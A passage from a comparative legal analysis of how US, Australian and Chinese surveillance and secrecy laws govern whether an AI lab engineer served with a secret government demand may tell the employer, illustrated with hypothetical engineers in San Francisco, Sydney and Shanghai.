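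An engineer could argue that the wording allows telling one trusted lawyer at the lab, because this does not endanger the secrecy of the operation. But directives are classified, and the document itself may set stricter terms. Section 798 of title 18 makes it a crime, with up to ten years in prison, to knowingly and willfully give an unauthorized person classified information about communications intelligence, and an engineer can't decide alone that a colleague is authorized.

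The government can also use the original FISA procedure, which requires a court order for each target. A surveillance court judge must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and is using or about to use the account or facility. The order can direct a carrier, "landlord, custodian, or other specified person" to provide the necessary help. As with a directive, the recipient must help in a way that protects the secrecy of the surveillance.

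"Specified person" isn't tied to the definition of a provider, so this route to an individual doesn't depend on part F. The term seems wide enough to include a systems administrator. This route has a safeguard that directives lack, because the judge would normally see who would receive the order.

The government uses these individual orders far less than Section 702. In 2025 it used them to target between 500 and 999 people for electronic surveillance, according to the Justice Department, while ODNI estimates that Section 702 had 349,823 targets. Of the 257 applications for individual orders that the government proposed that year, the judges turned down three completely and 15 in part, and changed the proposed orders in another 82.

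### A law that has lapsed but still binds

All of FISA's Title VII, including Section 702 and its definition of a provider, expired on June 12, 2026. Both houses of Congress tried and failed to extend Section 702 that week, then left Washington, as McDaniel (2026) reported for NPR. The surveillance court had reportedly approved a one-year certification in March, however, and collection continued under existing orders, which allow it until March 17, 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026).

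The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that, under the transition rules, a directive the government issued before the lapse stays in force until it expires. Providers keep their protection from lawsuits, and the court can still hold a provider in contempt for disobeying an order to comply. In 2008 the court read similar transition wording in an earlier surveillance law the same way. The report therefore gives little support to some commentators' suggestion that companies might now refuse to cooperate.

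It is less certain whether the government can send new directives to people who hadn't received one by June 12. The transition rules also keep existing "authorizations" in effect and continue to apply Title VII to them, which suggests that the power to direct providers lasts as long as the authorization. But the rules refer to directives already issued and do not expressly allow new ones. An engineer who received a first directive in December 2026 would have a reasonable argument to take to the court, but it would not be a safe basis for ignoring the directive.

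If Congress does nothing, the government will generally have to get an individual order for each target once the certification expires. One bill, H.R. 8035, would bring Section 702 back unchanged, including the employee wording. Another, S. 3893, would narrow the definition of a provider and require a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications.

Supporters of renewal want to act before the new Congress sits. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, described a plan to attach an extension to the annual defense bill. More than 25 civil society groups objected in a letter on November 12. The matter was unsettled on November 18, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a summary the anoni.net community published on December 4, reported no later decision. Most of the public argument is about warrants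 for Americans' data, so the definition of a provider could well return without much debate.

### The San Francisco engineer, twice

Suppose first that the FBI is investigating one of the lab's customers and serves an NSL on the lab in San Francisco. The letter reaches the legal department and names one account. A lawyer asks the engineer to look up the customer's name, address and sign-up date, and tells the engineer about the gag. The lab knows about the demand because its lawyers do, but its security team and board may not. The lab doesn't have to hand over the customer's conversations. It can also ask for a court to review the gag. Automattic, which runs WordPress.com, does this for every NSL it receives, according to its *National security*.

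The result is nearly the same if an FBI agent hands the letter directly to the engineer. Section 2709 requires the provider to comply, and unlike FISA, it doesn't define a provider to include employees. The engineer can take the letter straight to the lab's lawyers, and the section gives the agent no basis for telling the engineer not to.

Now suppose the document is a Section 702 directive addressed to the engineer by name. The target is a foreigner abroad who uses the lab's chatbot, and the directive requires the engineer to copy the target's conversations to a government system. The court has approved the general procedures but may not know about the engineer.

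The government could not properly use the directive to get the model's weights. A company incorporated in the United States is a US person, so Section 702 can't target the lab, and the weights aren't the customer's communications. But the government can demand all the help "necessary to accomplish the acquisition", which might include access to the servers, and that could expose much more than one customer's conversations.

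The engineer may not tell the lab without permission. The safest course is to ask the officials who served the directive for permission to inform the lab's general counsel, and to find an outside lawyer with a security clearance. The lawyer could argue in the surveillance court that the directive should have gone to the company. If the engineer refuses to comply, the government can ask the court to order compliance, and defying that order would be contempt. An engineer who obeys is protected from lawsuits over the help given, but this protection doesn't explicitly require the lab to keep employing someone it finds copying customers' data.

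So the law could leave the lab unaware if the court accepts the literal definition and the engineer can do the work alone. Officials have practical reasons to go to the company anyway. The lab can keep the collection running when an engineer changes jobs, and its security team won't mistake the copying for theft. A company's lawyers are also less likely to panic than a single employee. These reasons matter less if officials distrust the lab's management or expect it to resist.

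The government's published statistics would not reveal a directive to an individual engineer. ODNI counts court orders and surveillance targets, but not directives or their recipients. The court's orders are classified when issued, and the versions released later are often redacted. The public would probably learn of such a directive only if somebody leaked it, or if the engineer challenged it and the court published an opinion that described the recipient as an employee.

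## Australia: an exception that lets employee and employer talk

Australian employees can usually tell their employer about the secret demands that technology companies have worried about most. Since December 2018, Part 15 of the Telecommunications Act 1997 has let police and intelligence agencies order technology companies to help them. Revealing an order is a crime, except when the disclosure is connected with carrying it out. Software developers feared that agencies would use the law to make them work without their bosses' knowledge, and its wording gives that fear some support. A judge can also order an individual to help police get into a computer, and this lesser-known power is more likely to leave an employer unaware.

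### One request and two notices

The Parliament of Australia created Part 15 through the *Telecommunications and Other Legislation Amendment (Assistance and Access) Act 2018*. The intelligence agencies that can use it are ASIO, the domestic security service; ASIS, which spies abroad; and ASD, which handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity. "Interception agencies", which are mainly police forces, can use it too. The default durations in the table come from the Department of Home Affairs' *Industry assistance under Part 15 of the Telecommunications Act 1997*, a set of answers to common questions.

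| Instrument | Who gives it | What it does | Default duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance request | The head of ASIO, ASIS, ASD or an interception agency | Asks for voluntary help | 90 days |
| Technical assistance notice | The head of ASIO or an interception agency | Requires help the company can already give | 90 days |
| Technical capability notice | The Attorney-General, with the Communications Minister's approval | Requires the company to build a new ability to help, or to give help | 180 days |

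State police also need the federal police commissioner's approval before they give a notice. None of the three needs a judge's approval. In 2018 the interception agencies were the federal, state and Northern Territory police and the Australian Crime Commission. By March 2025 Parliament had added the National Anti-Corruption Commission and several state crime and integrity bodies, according to the Federal Register of Legislation (2025).

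A request or notice goes to a "designated communications provider", which includes anyone who provides an electronic service with at least one user in Australia. An electronic service is, roughly, one that lets people get text, data or other material over a network. A public chatbot clearly fits, so a lab would fail in Australia if it argued, as a British lab could, that its product isn't really a communications service.

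The help can include removing encryption that the company itself applied, installing software, changing a service, letting officers into a system, or "providing technical information". The Department of Home Affairs' *The Assistance and Access Act Issues Paper* gives the example of an agency that wants to know how a company's systems work so that it can build its own tools, and says that this needs no warrant. A lab might therefore have to explain how its production servers store conversations, which a British key notice couldn't require.

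A notice can't replace a warrant, however. If officers would need a warrant to read a customer's conversations, they can't use a notice to make the lab hand over those conversations, though they can use one to make the lab help carry out a warrant they already have. The same rule should protect model weights, since taking them would mean getting into the lab's computers. Police can use the powers only for crimes that carry at least three years in prison, and ASIO only to safeguard national security. No agency can require a company to build a systemic weakness (one that affects a whole class of technology) into its encryption or authentication.

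### Prison for talking, a fine for refusing

Section 317ZF makes unauthorized disclosure a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. It applies to providers, their employees, their contractors and the contractors' employees, as well as officials. It also applies to former members of these groups, so an engineer who leaves the lab is still bound. British law on notices is unclear on this point. The ban covers a notice's contents, what anyone did to comply, and even the fact that no notice exists, although companies may publish totals, including zero. The section sets no end date for the secrecy.

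The main exceptions allow disclosure:

- in connection with the administration or execution of Part 15;
- for legal proceedings related to Part 15;
- to get legal advice about Part 15;
- to the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security or the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who oversee the agencies;
- where another Australian law requires it.

A company can also ask for written permission to tell others. The agency head decides requests about assistance notices, and the Attorney-General decides those about capability notices.

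Refusing to comply is much less dangerous than talking, because it carries a civil penalty rather than a possible prison sentence. The Act sets the maximum in penalty units, whose value rises over time. At A$330 a unit, the value set in November 2024, the maximum is about A$15.7 million (47,619 units) for a company such as an AI lab and about A$78,500 (238 units) for an individual who counts as a provider. A lab can decline a voluntary request without penalty, and the agency has to tell it that the request is voluntary. But the secrecy offense covers requests too, so an employee who reveals one that the lab declined could still go to prison.

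### The developers' fear and the official answer

The worry that 1Password expressed in December 2018 spread quickly. In 2019, the Australian Computer Society (ACS) reported that some people feared the law could turn well-meaning employees into "sleeper agents", who might have to carry out a technical request without telling their employer and perhaps break their employment contract.

*Assistance and Access*, the Department of Home Affairs' list of myths about the law, calls media reports of this scenario "incorrect and misleading". According to the department, agencies serve notices on companies, and an individual can receive one only as a sole trader, who is in effect their own company. The department also says that even when a notice exists, employer and employee may discuss it under the exception for administration and execution. In a submission to Parliament that ACS quoted, the department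 added that an officer might hand or send a notice to an individual employee but would still be serving the company, and that the employee "can and should" discuss it with the employer in order to act on it.

Some companies were not reassured. The department acknowledged advice from industry that perceptions of the law had materially affected the Australian market and Australian companies' ability to compete abroad.

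The developers' case begins with section 317C, which defines a provider as "a person" who does any of fifteen things. One of them is developing or updating software for an online service with Australian users, which many engineers do every day. The last two items apply only to a "constitutional corporation", broadly a trading, financial or foreign company. Parliament could have excluded individuals from the other thirteen items in the same way, but it didn't. The separate penalty for providers that aren't companies also shows that individuals can be providers.

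The rest of Part 15 mostly supports the department's view. The secrecy offense and the section that protects people from lawsuits over help they gave both list "an employee of a designated communications provider" separately from the provider, which there would be little need to do if every employed developer were already a provider. The smaller penalty makes sense for freelancers and sole traders. The American surveillance law FISA expressly counts a provider's employees as providers, but Part 15 has no such provision.

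The department's argument about service is weaker. It relies on section 317ZL, which adds to the ways the law already allows an agency to deliver a notice. For example, the agency can send it to an address that the company has nominated. If a foreign company has no registered or principal office in Australia, the agency can leave the notice at any Australian address where the company does business. The section doesn't stop an officer from handing the notice to an engineer, and it doesn't define who can be a provider.

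Two of the department's pages also seem to disagree. The list of myths says the law is about help from companies, "not people acting in their capacity as an employee". The answers to common questions say that, except for sole traders, a notice "would only be served on an individual in their capacity as an employee". The first page is probably about who has to obey the notice, and the second about who physically receives it. The second page also says that an employee who is the first point of contact should pass the notice to their superiors "as required to fulfil its requirements", which would make no sense if the notice were meant to bypass them.

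On balance, the department's interpretation is better, but a court would start with the words of the Act, and neither page binds an agency that wants to argue for the literal definition.

### How far the exception goes

Even if a court accepted that definition and an agency gave a notice to an engineer personally, the engineer would still have the exceptions. The first allows disclosure "in connection with" the execution of Part 15. The engineer would be using the lab's servers and credentials to do the work, so telling the lab seems closely connected to it. The exception doesn't require disclosure to be necessary, which weakens any argument by the agency that the engineer could do the work without telling anyone. The equivalent exception in the American rule on national security letters is narrower, because it covers only people who have to know so that the company can comply.

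The department describes the exception more cautiously than the statute does. In its list of myths, it says that employer and employee may talk "in the normal course of their duty". An engineer who tells a manager in order to get the work approved is safe under either version. Telling the security team, so that it doesn't mistake the work for an attack, is probably fine too. It would be harder to justify telling the whole board so that it can consider moving the servers out of Australia, because that has more to do with avoiding future notices than with complying with this one.

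The exception for legal advice also helps. It doesn't require the lawyer to be the engineer's own, so the lab's legal department should qualify. An engineer who is unsure whether they may tell a manager can ask the lab's general counsel.

Part 15 also partly addresses 1Password's question about being lied to. The listed forms of help include acts that conceal a covert operation, but the Act excludes false or misleading statements and dishonest conduct, so an agency can't use that item to order an engineer to lie to a manager. The agency might still ask for help that a security team would find alarming. The department's examples of concealment include deleting an audit log about a computer access warrant, although the log in that example is on a customer's device.

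Agencies also normally have to consult the provider before they give a compulsory notice, so the process is poorly suited to keeping a request secret from the company. For a new capability, the consultation must last at least 28 days, according to the issues paper, and the company can ask for an assessment by a retired senior judge and a technical expert. An agency can skip consultation in some urgent cases.

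### What the reviewers wanted, and what Parliament changed

In March 2019, Parliament's intelligence and security committee asked James Renwick, then the independent monitor of Australia's national security laws, to review the Act (Corrs Chambers Westgarth, *Australia’s security monitor recommends changes to controversial anti-encryption legislation*, 2020). The Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security (2020) published his report, *Trust but Verify*, on July 10, 2020. Renwick wanted to move the power to issue notices from agency heads and the government to a new judicial oversight body (Sadler, *Encryption laws need judicial oversight*). The committee then resumed its own inquiry. At a hearing, the software company Atlassian and the Law Council of Australia supported Renwick's report (Sadler, *Encryption laws near a ‘significant turning point’*).

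Renwick's proposal would have mattered to employees because someone outside the agency would have had to look at each notice, including whom it addressed. Parliament had not adopted it by March 2025. In the Federal Register of Legislation's text from that month, agency heads still give assistance notices and the Attorney-General gives capability notices. The definition of a provider still begins with "a person" and doesn't exclude employees, although excluding them would be the simplest way to settle the question the developers had raised more than six years earlier.

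Agencies seem to prefer persuasion in practice. Bronskill (2026) reported in *Australian ‘lawful access’ system relies on co-operation, official tells senators* that a senior Australian official told Canadian senators on November 23, 2026, that the system relies heavily on cooperation between law enforcement and technology companies. This fits the department's account, since it is hard for agencies to cooperate with a company that doesn't know it is helping. But the official has an interest in making the system sound friendly, and a company may cooperate partly because a compulsory notice could follow.

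The law requires agencies to count their requests and notices. The department says an annual report includes police figures and the types of offense involved, and the 2018 Act requires ASIO's annual report to include totals. Neither requirement covers who at a company received a notice, so even complete figures wouldn't show whether an agency had ever tried to treat an engineer as a provider.

### Orders that name a person

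Patrick Fair, then a partner at the law firm Baker McKenzie, warned in the ACS article that a Part 15 order may relate to operations in which "you cannot tell anybody anything". He advised employers not to give staff a blanket instruction to report everything about an order. The exceptions in section 317ZF lift only the secrecy that section imposes, so whether employees can talk to their employer depends on which law the officer is using.

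Section 3LA of the Crimes Act 1914 expressly applies to individuals. Police with a search warrant can ask a magistrate to order a named person to help them access, copy or read data held in a computer or accessible from it. The person can be a suspect, an employee of the computer's owner or a system administrator, as long as they know about the computer or how it is protected. An engineer at an AI lab could clearly be named in such an order. Refusing can lead to five years in prison, or ten in serious cases.

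Section 3LA has no secrecy clause of its own, though. Police generally carry out such searches openly, and if they search the lab's office, they must give a copy of the warrant to whoever is there on the lab's behalf. The engineer can therefore normally tell the lab about the order, but tipping off a customer under investigation might be a crime for other reasons.

The Surveillance Devices Act 2004 is more of a problem for employers. Changes made in 2018 let police get a warrant to enter a computer covertly and take data relevant to an investigation, called a computer access warrant. Under section 64A, they can also ask a judge or a tribunal member to order a named person to help. The order can apply to much the same people as under the Crimes Act, including employees and system administrators, and the maximum sentence for refusing is ten years.

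Section 45 of the same Act makes it a crime for anyone to reveal "protected information", which includes the existence of a warrant. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or ten if the disclosure would endanger someone or prejudice an investigation. An engineer could hardly explain an assistance order to a manager without revealing the warrant behind it. The exceptions are mostly for investigations, court cases and oversight, and there is none for employers. An engineer who needs a colleague's approval to get into the system could argue that telling the colleague serves the investigation, but an engineer who can do everything alone couldn't make that argument.

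All four conditions for keeping a lab completely unaware can therefore hold in Australia. The safeguard is that a judge or tribunal member must approve both the warrant and the order, whereas in some cases a British key notice needs only permission from within the executive. But the judge or tribunal member doesn't have to consider whether the employer should know.

ASIO can also use a compulsory questioning warrant to require someone who has never been charged with anything to appear and answer questions, and refusing is a crime, as The Echo's *The law of silence* (2026) explains. The Senate passed a bill on these powers on August 20, 2026. The Echo's headline says the government made them permanent, while Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *ASIO’s “Police State” Compulsory Questioning Regime Has Been Expanded* (2026) says they became wider but not permanent.

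Under rules Parliament adopted in 2020, revealing a questioning warrant while it is in force carries up to five years in prison. For two years afterwards, it is also a crime to reveal operational information learned because of the warrant. The person questioned may talk to a lawyer and complain to oversight bodies, but needs permission to tell an employer. Such a warrant can require an engineer to answer questions and produce records, but not to go back to work and copy files every week. It is therefore more useful for learning how a lab's servers work than for getting continuing access to them.

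### The Sydney engineer

Suppose the engineer works in Sydney for a San Francisco lab, and a federal police officer emails the engineer a technical assistance notice. The police already have a warrant for a customer's conversations and want help carrying it out. The engineer should send the notice to the lab's legal department and not discuss it more widely. If the document looks odd, the lab can check whether it is real with the agency or with the Ombudsman, who is told about every genuine police notice.

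Head office can probably know too. The exception for carrying out a notice isn't limited to one company in a group, and if the American parent runs the servers, the Sydney office can hardly comply without the parent's help. The parent may well be a provider itself, because it offers the chatbot to Australians. If the engineer would have to copy the conversations from a server in the United States, and that would break American law there, the lab has a defense against the Australian penalty for refusing. Where someone works matters more here than their citizenship, since the department says the law doesn't let agencies compel Australian citizens who work for communications companies abroad.

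The lab can give the agencies an address for notices, such as a mailbox that its lawyers monitor. A notice sent there counts as served, so officers have less reason to approach an individual engineer first.

If instead the notice names the engineer as the provider, the engineer can take it to the lab's lawyers for advice about Part 15. They would probably argue that the notice is invalid because the lab, not the engineer, provides the service. An officer who says the engineer can't talk to the lab's lawyers is asking for more secrecy than section 317ZF requires.

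The result is different if the officer brings an assistance order under the Surveillance Devices Act. The engineer must then help police get into the customer's account, and must not tell the lab without permission. The order would be a poor way to get the model's weights, because they are unlikely to be evidence against a customer, but the engineer might have to use credentials that open much more than one account. The engineer's best course is to ask the officers, before starting, for written permission to tell the general counsel. The officers have some reason to agree, because the lab's security team might otherwise see an employee copying a customer's data at an odd hour and lock the account halfway through.

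## China: a general duty to assist and keep silent

Chinese law gives an engineer no general right to tell an employer about a secret request from an intelligence agency. Britain, the United States and Australia mostly regulate particular orders, and their statutes set out who can receive each one. China's intelligence law instead requires every organization and citizen to help with intelligence work and keep its secrets, and an officer can invoke the law without serving a formal notice. The engineer's freedom to talk depends largely on whether the request is a state secret, which the agency that made it usually decides.

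### Help without a formal notice

The broadest duty is in the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic* (2017), amended in 2018. Under Article 7, every organization and citizen must support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and must keep any secrets they learn about that work. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies require any relevant organization or citizen to give "necessary support, assistance or cooperation", according to the English summary by China Justice Observer (2020).

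The agencies are the state security organs (the Ministry of State Security and its local branches), the intelligence branches of the police, and military intelligence. Article 14 doesn't require them to put a request in writing, get a judge's approval or set an end date. The law doesn't limit the duty to certain kinds of company, so a lab couldn't avoid it by arguing, as it might in Britain, that it isn't a communications business. The duty covers both organizations and citizens, so an agency can approach either the lab's Shanghai subsidiary or the subsidiary's Chinese staff.

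Article 12 also lets the agencies form cooperative relationships with individuals and entrust them with tasks. This makes recruitment harder to distinguish from legal compulsion, because an officer could propose such a relationship and mention the duty to assist in the same conversation.

Anyone who obstructs intelligence work risks a warning or up to 15 days' detention under Article 28, or prosecution if the conduct amounts to a crime. The agency can also recommend that the person's employer discipline them, which could reveal the request to the lab. The law sets no separate penalty for refusing to help. An engineer who politely declined could argue that this wasn't obstruction, but the article doesn't define the word.

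### Officers with papers

The National People's Congress' *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) sets out a more formal procedure. When state security officers investigate espionage, Article 32 requires the individuals and organizations concerned to provide information truthfully, and they "may not refuse". Article 26 lets officers consult and take relevant documents and data with approval from the head of a state security organ at city level or above. Under Article 31, at least two officers must attend and show their work certificates and other legal documents, and the people concerned sign the written record.

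These formalities help an engineer tell a genuine demand from one made by an impostor or by an official asking for a favor. But the approval comes from the agency's own hierarchy, so nobody outside the agency is involved. Article 26 also forbids officers to take more than the assignment requires. Investigating one customer would not obviously justify taking the model's weights, but the engineer may not know what the assignment is.

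Article 32 of the counterespionage law applies to "individuals", so it covers a foreign national working in Shanghai, while the intelligence law's general duty to assist applies only to organizations and citizens. Article 70 of the counterespionage law extends the relevant parts of that law to work against other threats to national security, so officers don't always need to suspect spying.

Article 8 requires citizens and organizations to keep confidential both state secrets and "the secrets concerning the counterespionage work" that they have learned. Article 60 punishes disclosure only of state secrets, so an engineer who revealed a counterespionage secret that wasn't a state secret would breach Article 8 without falling under that part of Article 60. However, Article 60 also punishes intentional obstruction. If the engineer told the lab and the lab locked the account that officers were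 using, the officers might call that obstruction.

| Law | Duty to help | Duty of silence | Penalty for revealing state secrets, short of a crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Law | Articles 7 and 14 | Article 7 | Warning or up to 15 days' detention (Article 29) |
| Counterespionage Law | Articles 8, 26 and 32 | Article 8 | Warning or up to 10 days' detention, with a possible fine of up to 30,000 yuan (Article 60) |
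| Law on Guarding State Secrets | No general duty to help intelligence agencies | Article 5 | Disciplinary action and loss of any illegal gains (Article 57) |

All three laws allow prosecution for more serious leaks, but they leave the prison sentences to China's criminal law.

### How a request becomes a state secret

The legislature revised the Law on Guarding State Secrets in February 2024, effective May 1. The revision kept the original definition of a state secret, according to *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (Ross, 2024). Under Article 2 of the *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (National People's Congress, 2024), a matter is a state secret only if it has a vital bearing on national security and interests, officials have identified it as secret "by legal procedures", and only a limited number of people may know it for a given period. An officer therefore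 can't turn a conversation into a state secret just by asking the engineer to keep quiet.

The officer's agency probably can, however. Under Article 13, officials must classify certain matters if a leak could do harm. These include secrets about "activities for safeguarding state security" and criminal investigations, so a request for help with an intelligence operation fits easily. According to the full Chinese text in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), the official handling a matter proposes a classification, and the head of the organization or someone the head has chosen approves it (Article 16). Police and state security organs set the level of secrecy within their own work (Article 17).

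They are supposed to follow official catalogs. Under the State Secrecy Bureau's *国家秘密定密管理规定*, classification rules in force since May 2025, a catalog gives each item's level of secrecy, how long it stays secret and who may know it. The 2024 law requires officials to publish the catalogs only "within the relevant scope", so an engineer may be unable to check whether a request for server access is listed. The 2025 rules also provide for derivative classification, which covers secrets that arise when an organization carries out something already classified. A written request made for a classified operation would probably be classified this way.

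Secret documents should be marked, and Article 22 forbids officials to mark anything that isn't secret, so the engineer can tell fairly reliably whether a document is secret. A spoken request has no marking to check. If someone is later suspected of leaking, the national or provincial secrecy department decides whether the matter was a state secret (Article 53). Government bodies and entities that handle state secrets can get a ruling earlier if they are unsure (Article 25), but the article doesn't give individuals that option, so the engineer might learn whether the request was a state secret only after telling the lab about it.

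The rules do place some limits on classification. The implementing regulations of the State Council (2024), China's cabinet, forbid officials to classify information that the law requires them to publish. They took effect on September 1, 2024, according to Xinhua's *China unveils rules for implementing Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024). The 2025 classification rules tell officials to classify as little, and as precisely, as possible. But the 2024 law provides for punishing over-classification only when it has serious consequences (Article 58), which gives an agency little incentive to decide that its own request isn't secret.

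Secrecy normally lasts at most 10, 20 or 30 years, depending on the classification level, and then ends automatically unless officials have extended it. On paper, this is better than the British secrecy duty for notices, which has no end date, but it is little help to an employer who wants to find out soon.

The 2024 revision also introduced "work secrets", meaning information that isn't a state secret but could do some harm if it leaked. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* explains that this category applies mainly to government staff, though it also calls the concept ambiguous. If the category does apply mainly to them, it restricts government officers more than company engineers. JETRO's *中華人民共和国国家秘密保護法* (2026), a Japanese translation updated in March, still gives the 2024 revision as the latest version of the law.

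### Employers, lawyers and courts

None of the three laws has an exception for telling an employer. The closest provision is Article 21 of the state secrets law, which requires officials to limit each secret to as few people as possible, naming them individually where they can. Anyone outside that group who needs the information for work must get approval from the head of the organization concerned, or from someone the head has chosen. A state security organ could use this procedure to inform the lab's general counsel. As in Britain, the engineer would need the state's permission to tell the lab, but China has no equivalent of Britain's Judicial Commissioner, who can give permission without the agency's agreement.

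Telling a foreign employer is harder still. Under Article 37, separate rules apply when officials or entities give state secrets to organizations abroad or to organizations that foreigners have set up in China, which could well include the lab's Shanghai subsidiary. Article 29 bans any mention of state secrets in private communications and bans sending them over networks without approved protection, so a message on the lab's internal chat could violate it.

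Article 4 of the counterespionage law also defines espionage to include illegally providing state secrets, or other documents and data related to national security, in collusion with an overseas organization. Officials could try to apply this to an engineer who warned the head office in San Francisco. That would be an aggressive reading, because the engineer would only be reporting a problem at work. But the article isn't limited to foreign governments, and the engineer would find it hard to rule that reading out.

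The laws don't mention legal advice either. British, American and Australian rules often let the recipient of a demand consult a lawyer without permission. In China, a lawyer isn't among the people allowed to know about the request, at least if it is a state secret. The engineer could still ask a lawyer general questions about the duty to assist without revealing that an officer had called.

Article 68 of the counterespionage law, in the National People's Congress' English text, allows review of administrative penalties, compulsory measures and licensing decisions. The person affected has 60 days to ask for administrative reconsideration, and can sue within 15 days of an unfavorable result. The article doesn't list requests for help, so the engineer would have no clear route to a judge until officials had punished them for refusing or for talking.

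The engineer can complain earlier that an officer has abused power or broken the law. Article 52 allows complaints to a higher-level state security organ, the supervisory authorities or the procuratorate, which is China's prosecution service. Article 27 of the intelligence law gives a similar right. Whoever takes the complaint has to investigate and report the result. But Article 52 doesn't give those bodies the power to let the engineer tell the lab, and a complaint doesn't help much against a request that is lawful but unwelcome. Outsiders can hardly judge how well such complaints work, since the relevant ones would involve classified operations.

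### How far the duty to assist reaches

Scholars and governments disagree about whether the intelligence law creates an unlimited duty. Tanner (2017) argued in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* that it imposes "ill-defined and open-ended" obligations on foreigners doing business in China, and particularly on their Chinese partners and co-workers. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC 2023) said that China's security laws may compel Chinese nationals who work for American firms in China to assist Chinese intelligence efforts.

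The law's wording supports them, because Articles 7 and 14 don't list the kinds of help an agency can require, and they don't exempt any profession. But the wording is most of the evidence. Tanner wrote less than a month after the law passed, before anyone could know how agencies would use it. NCSC is part of a rival government and wrote only that the laws "may" have this effect.

The narrower reading also relies on the text. Article 7 requires assistance "in accordance with the law", which could mean that the duty exists only where another statute sets it out. Article 14 covers only necessary help. Articles 8 and 19 require the agencies to respect people's lawful rights and stay within their powers. The law also sets no separate penalty for simply refusing to help.

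Much of this dispute concerns Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. To calm fears that it would have to spy for Beijing, the company commissioned a 37-page opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun and submitted it to the US communications regulator, the Financial Times reported. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, published an analysis of the opinion in March 2019 and found it unconvincing. In a post quoted in *Huawei - Taking a Fall, Hoping for a Call*, he acknowledged that Jacques deLisle of the University of Pennsylvania had submitted a statement largely supporting Huawei's position, so the disagreement is not simply between Chinese and Western lawyers.

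Critics have also questioned how independent Huawei's advice was. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* points out that Zhong Lun's managing partner was also a deputy Communist Party secretary. Huawei's promotional material in Poland cited a review by the law firm Clifford Chance as an independent legal opinion, although the review contained a disclaimer that it was not such an opinion on Chinese law. These are good reasons not to defer to the documents, but they don't show that the narrow reading is wrong.

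Chinese officials have defended the law mainly by talking about companies abroad. Zhang Yesui, a vice-minister of foreign affairs, acknowledged that organizations and citizens have to assist intelligence work, but said that China asks its companies to "strictly abide by local laws" overseas. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson has also said that Chinese institutions don't require companies to install back doors. Zhang's statement might reassure a foreign customer of Huawei, but it offers no protection to an engineer in Shanghai, who is subject to Chinese law.

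The intelligence law may also have changed less than the reaction to it suggests. In 2012, five years before it passed, a US congressional investigation concluded that Chinese law appeared to oblige Huawei and its competitor ZTE to cooperate with such requests, though it didn't find any security breach. CCAS's *China-National Intelligence Law* notes that other statutes, especially the earlier counterespionage law, already granted similar powers. According to the Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, the law codifies existing practice but also adds significant new principles. Jeremy Daum of China Law Translate seems to have seen similar continuity in the 2023 counterespionage revision. According to the entry *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China*, he titled his notes on it "Bad as it Ever Was".

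The narrow reading is a reasonable interpretation of the text, and a lawyer could use it to defend an engineer who had refused a request. But it is a poor guide to what an engineer can safely do, because no independent body decides whether a request is "necessary" or "in accordance with the law" before the engineer has to answer it. Evidence about actual requests would be more useful than further study of Article 7. One of the few detailed accounts comes from the US charges in 2020 against a Zoom employee in China, which a later section describes.

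### The Shanghai engineer

Suppose the engineer is a Chinese citizen who works in Shanghai for the subsidiary of a San Francisco lab. Two state security officers investigating espionage arrive with certificates and a marked document, and want one customer's conversations. The engineer can't lawfully refuse to provide relevant evidence, and can't tell the lab without permission if the document is a state secret. The engineer's best course is to ask the officers, before starting, to approve disclosure to the general counsel. Like the police in Sydney, the officers would want to avoid a locked account, so they have a reason to agree.

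The law's text and a reasonable employee's fears differ most when a single officer invites the engineer for coffee, asks how the lab trains its model and suggests not mentioning the meeting at work. The officer has shown no document, and a request to be discreet doesn't classify the meeting as secret, so the engineer might be free to tell the lab. But the engineer can't check the catalogs or safely give a lawyer the details, knows that officials could later decide the meeting was secret, and would be disclosing it to a foreign company.

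Most people would keep quiet, especially since the authorities can also detain them and stop them from leaving the country. Amnesty International's *China*, a submission on the draft intelligence law, warned that the draft's vague concepts created a risk of arbitrary detention.

If the engineer were French, the intelligence law's general duties to assist wouldn't apply, because they cover only citizens and organizations. The engineer would still have to give evidence in an espionage investigation. If the engineer broke the counterespionage law, the state security ministry could also order them to leave China, and if it deported them, its decision would be final.

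If a lab did find out, a manager who fired the engineer for copying files might be accused of retaliation. Article 52 of the counterespionage law forbids retaliation against anyone who has helped a state security organ, and Article 60 allows up to ten days' detention and a fine for violators. Keeping the weights and the most powerful credentials out of the Shanghai office from the start would be much safer, since a general access rule doesn't punish anyone for helping.

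Asking questions has also become riskier. Decree 834, a recent Chinese decree, restricts certain kinds of supply-chain investigation, according to Morgan Lewis' *China's Counter-Sanctions Framework Raises More Questions for Multinational Companies* (2026). The decree doesn't impose a duty of secrecy, and an ordinary conversation between a manager and an engineer doesn't look like a supply-chain investigation. But a lab that wanted to ask its Chinese hosting or hardware suppliers about government access would need to check whether the decree covered its questions. Morgan Lewis warns that several overlapping Chinese laws can apply to different parts of the same activity.

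## Internal reporting rules: what a lab can require of its staff

A lab could put a clause in every employment contract requiring staff to tell the legal department about any government approach or demand that concerns their work. Anyone who kept quiet could lose their job. The clause would cost little and would probably reveal some bribes, threats and odd invitations. It would work badly when an employee is under a valid secrecy duty, because they would have to break the law to keep their job.

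### A contract against a criminal statute

The argument for the reporting clause is that an engineer who has just met an intelligence officer may not know what to do, and the clause gives them a reason to speak and someone to call. The engineer can also tell the officer that staff must report such conversations under their contracts, and an officer who was bluffing may drop the matter.

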